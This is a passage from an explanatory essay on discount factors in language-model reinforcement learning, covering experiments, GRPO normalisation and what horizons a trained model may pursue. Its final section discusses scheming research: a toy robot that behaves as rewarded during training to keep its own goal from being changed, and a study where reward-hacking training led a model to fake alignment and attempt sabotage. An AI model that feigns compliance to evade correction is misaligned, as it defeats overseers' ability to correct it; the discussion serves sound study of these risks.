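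The two printed games come from separate training runs. With γ = 0.9, a mean horizon of 10 turns, the model guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, which left 22 as the only possible number. With γ = 0.999, a mean horizon of 1,000 turns, it first guessed 14 and 22, repeated an earlier guess on turn ten and ran out of turns.

If the only reward is 1 for finding the number, binary search is best for every γ between 0 and 1, because no other strategy finds more of the 50 numbers within any given number of guesses. An exact maximiser would therefore play the same way at both values of γ, so the difference between the two runs must come from learning. Winning on turn six instead of turn ten raises the return by 52% when γ is 0.9, but by only 0.4% when γ is 0.999, and random variation between games can easily hide a difference that small.

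Here the reward is only a few turns away, and a low γ makes a small difference in delay easier to detect. In other learners, a low γ had the opposite effect because it made distant rewards hard to detect.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failed game to the lack of an incentive to finish early. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that runs out of turns misses the reward at any γ. They also list this game among those with rewards at individual turns, so the model may have learned from more than the outcome.

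The discount in this experiment applies per turn rather than per token, so the model could write up to 4,096 tokens before each guess without lowering its return.

### An agent doing household tasks

*Cross-Rollout Bellman Closure for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests four discount factors on ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent does household tasks such as cleaning or heating an object. An attempt lasts at most 50 actions. Success earns a reward of 10 and failure earns 0, with a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions.

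Their method starts eight attempts at a task from the same position and finds situations that several attempts passed through. It calculates a discounted chance of success for each situation from the actions and outcomes seen there. Each action gets credit according to how much it improved that chance. The training algorithm adds this credit, with a weight of five, to an undiscounted score for the whole attempt, with a weight of one.

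The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct three times for each discount factor and measured how often it completed its tasks.

| Discount factor | Mean horizon | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 actions | 95.6% |
| 0.98 | 50 actions | 96.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 actions | 95.3% |
| 1.00 | none | 93.4% |

The three discounted versions are too close to rank, because results varied by up to 1.6 points between runs with the same setting. The undiscounted version scored 2.7 points below the best one, a difference of between three and four of the 128 test tasks. This is modest evidence from three runs, but success was measured without discounting, so the measure doesn't favour any γ.

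One likely reason for the gap is that discounting favors faster routes. Suppose two actions always lead to success, one after 3 more steps and the other after 30. They have the same value with a discount factor of 1, but values of 0.94 and 0.55 with a factor of 0.98. The simulation stops every attempt after 50 actions, so an agent that learns to take quicker routes runs out of time less often. Ren and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

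### When normalising cancels the discount

A common way to train language models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Ayoub and colleagues used. It generates a group of answers to the same question and scores each one against the others:

score = (return − group mean) / group standard deviation

The model then becomes more likely to produce answers with positive scores and less likely to produce those with negative ones. If discounting multiplies every return in the group by the same factor, it multiplies the mean and standard deviation by that factor too, so the factor cancels out of the scores.

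If a model generates eight answers of 5,000 tokens each, four correct (reward 1) and four wrong (reward 0), then with γ = 0.999 each correct answer has a discounted return of 0.0067 at its first token. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both half of that return, gives the correct answers a score of +1 and the wrong ones −1, the same as without discounting. The algorithm uses the actual reward instead of a separate network's estimate, so there are no estimation errors to obscure a small return.

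Differences in length between correct answers affect their scores. Suppose a group has two wrong answers and two correct ones, which are 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long. At γ = 0.999, the shorter correct answer scores 1.61, the longer one 0.06 and each wrong one −0.84. Adding 5,000 tokens to both correct answers would leave the scores unchanged. But if one correct answer were over 1,100 tokens longer than the other, the longer one would have a negative score, and training would make it less likely.

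Normalising can also weaken the designer's control over how strongly γ penalises length. In a group of two correct answers, of 200 and 300 tokens, the shorter scores +1 and the longer −1 for every γ below 1. A γ of 0.9999, meant as a gentle preference for brevity, then penalises the longer answer as much as a γ of 0.9 does.

A very short horizon can matter little, as shown by the results Ren and colleagues report for an earlier method, GraphGPO. GraphGPO gives each step credit according to the shortest observed route to success. On ALFWorld it used a discount factor of 0.10, which gives a mean horizon of about 1.1 actions, so a success 20 actions away had a weight of 10⁻²⁰. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way still completed 90% of its tasks. An undiscounted score for the whole attempt contributed to that result, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of normalising.

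The cancellation fails if the algorithm limits how much it enlarges small differences. The method of Ren and colleagues, for example, never divides by less than 0.1. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an action that always succeeds after 40 steps and one that always fails. With a discount of 0.98, the two actions get full scores of +1 and −1. With a discount of 0.95, their values differ so little that they get only +0.64 and −0.64.

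It also fails when part of the reward isn't discounted. Suppose a correct answer earned a reward of 1, which is discounted, and correct formatting earned another 0.1, which isn't. At γ = 0.999, correctness would be worth less than formatting after about 2,300 reasoning tokens. Dividing both rewards by the same standard deviation wouldn't change which is larger. The formatting reward would then compete with the distant reward for correctness, as the rewards for gold and towers competed with the reward for winning in Dota 2.

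Which turns the algorithm normalises together also matters. Liu and colleagues pool the turns of many games. With γ = 0.9, the first turn of a game won in ten turns has 39% of the last turn's return, so it gets a lower score although both turns belong to the same win.

### What the trained model aims at

A horizon in the training objective affects how training changes the model. The finished model need not have the same horizon, or calculate returns at all. In the tests by Ayoub and colleagues, for example, the trained models simply produced the most likely next token. A model can learn to write short answers without having speed as a goal, and it could in principle have goals that training never measured.

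In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines whether a model might come to care about what happens after an episode ends. He defines the "incentivized episode" as the period after an action in which the action's consequences can affect training updates. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July, that period could be at most six months. For a model rewarded at the end of each answer, the period usually ends with the answer. Setting γ to 1 gives full weight to every reward within the episode and none to anything later.

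Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that can, each day, take a reward of 1 or give 10 to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, taking the reward returns 1 and giving returns 0, so training favours taking it. If both days were in one episode, giving would be better for any γ above 0.1. The end of an episode therefore works like applying a discount factor of zero to later rewards. Carlsmith reports that simple policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, learn to take the reward in this kind of test.

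The boundary between episodes depends on how developers write the training program. If an algorithm's estimate of later rewards carried over from the end of one game to the start of the next, the agent would also get credit for rewards from the next game. GEM therefore marks the end of each episode so that the training program can stop the estimate there.

So there is a strong case that this training gives a model no direct incentive to pursue payoffs after the episode ends. Ignoring them would not lower its score, but giving up reward during the episode to gain something later would, and the next update would make that behaviour less likely.

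The opposing argument starts from the fact that the same behaviour can serve different goals. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. Carlsmith points out that a model whose goal is to maximise coins over all time might do just as well as one whose goal covers only those ten minutes. Training could leave the model with the longer-term goal because that goal is simpler in some sense, or because the pressure for reward is too weak to remove it. He compares this with human evolution, which never selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years later, yet some people care about those effects.

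Developers may also encourage longer aims on purpose. A grader can reward a business plan today for the profit it is expected to bring in ten years. The reward arrives within the episode, but the best way to earn it may be to plan ten years ahead, provided the grader can tell real planning from a convincing imitation.

If a model did acquire such an aim, its behaviour in training might not reveal it. Carlsmith reproduces a toy example in which training rewards a robot for going to place A, while the robot wants to go to place B. There are two training episodes, after which the robot can be changed, and then three episodes in which it can't. Going to B at once gives the robot one visit before training changes its goal. Going to A twice preserves the goal and allows three visits later. If the robot values each episode δ times as much as the one before, it waits when

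δ² + δ³ + δ⁴ > 1

which requires δ to be above about 0.68. This δ belongs to the robot's own goal and has no connection with the γ in its training. A robot with a lower δ would go to B immediately, and training would correct it.

The more recent *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that concern about models that seek reward on the current episode should extend to models with similar motivations. A model might instead want each action to be reinforced, or want developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. The first aim concerns less than a full episode, while the second can extend far beyond one. The organisation's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls these aims plausible because they are simple and fit well across many kinds of training, but describes its analysis as speculation. We can't infer which aim a model has from the value of γ, since all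 of them can lead to the same rewarded answers.

Experiments have since shown that training can produce harmful behaviour it never directly rewarded. In one, researchers taught a language model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on real ones. The model learned to cheat, and in other settings it also pretended to be aligned and attempted sabotage. This supports the claim that aims can spread beyond the rewarded task. It is weaker evidence that they extend beyond the episode, because a model can sabotage work for the sake of something within the same episode. A more direct test would offer a model less reward now in exchange for a result after the episode, though a model like the robot might refuse the offer while it expected further training.
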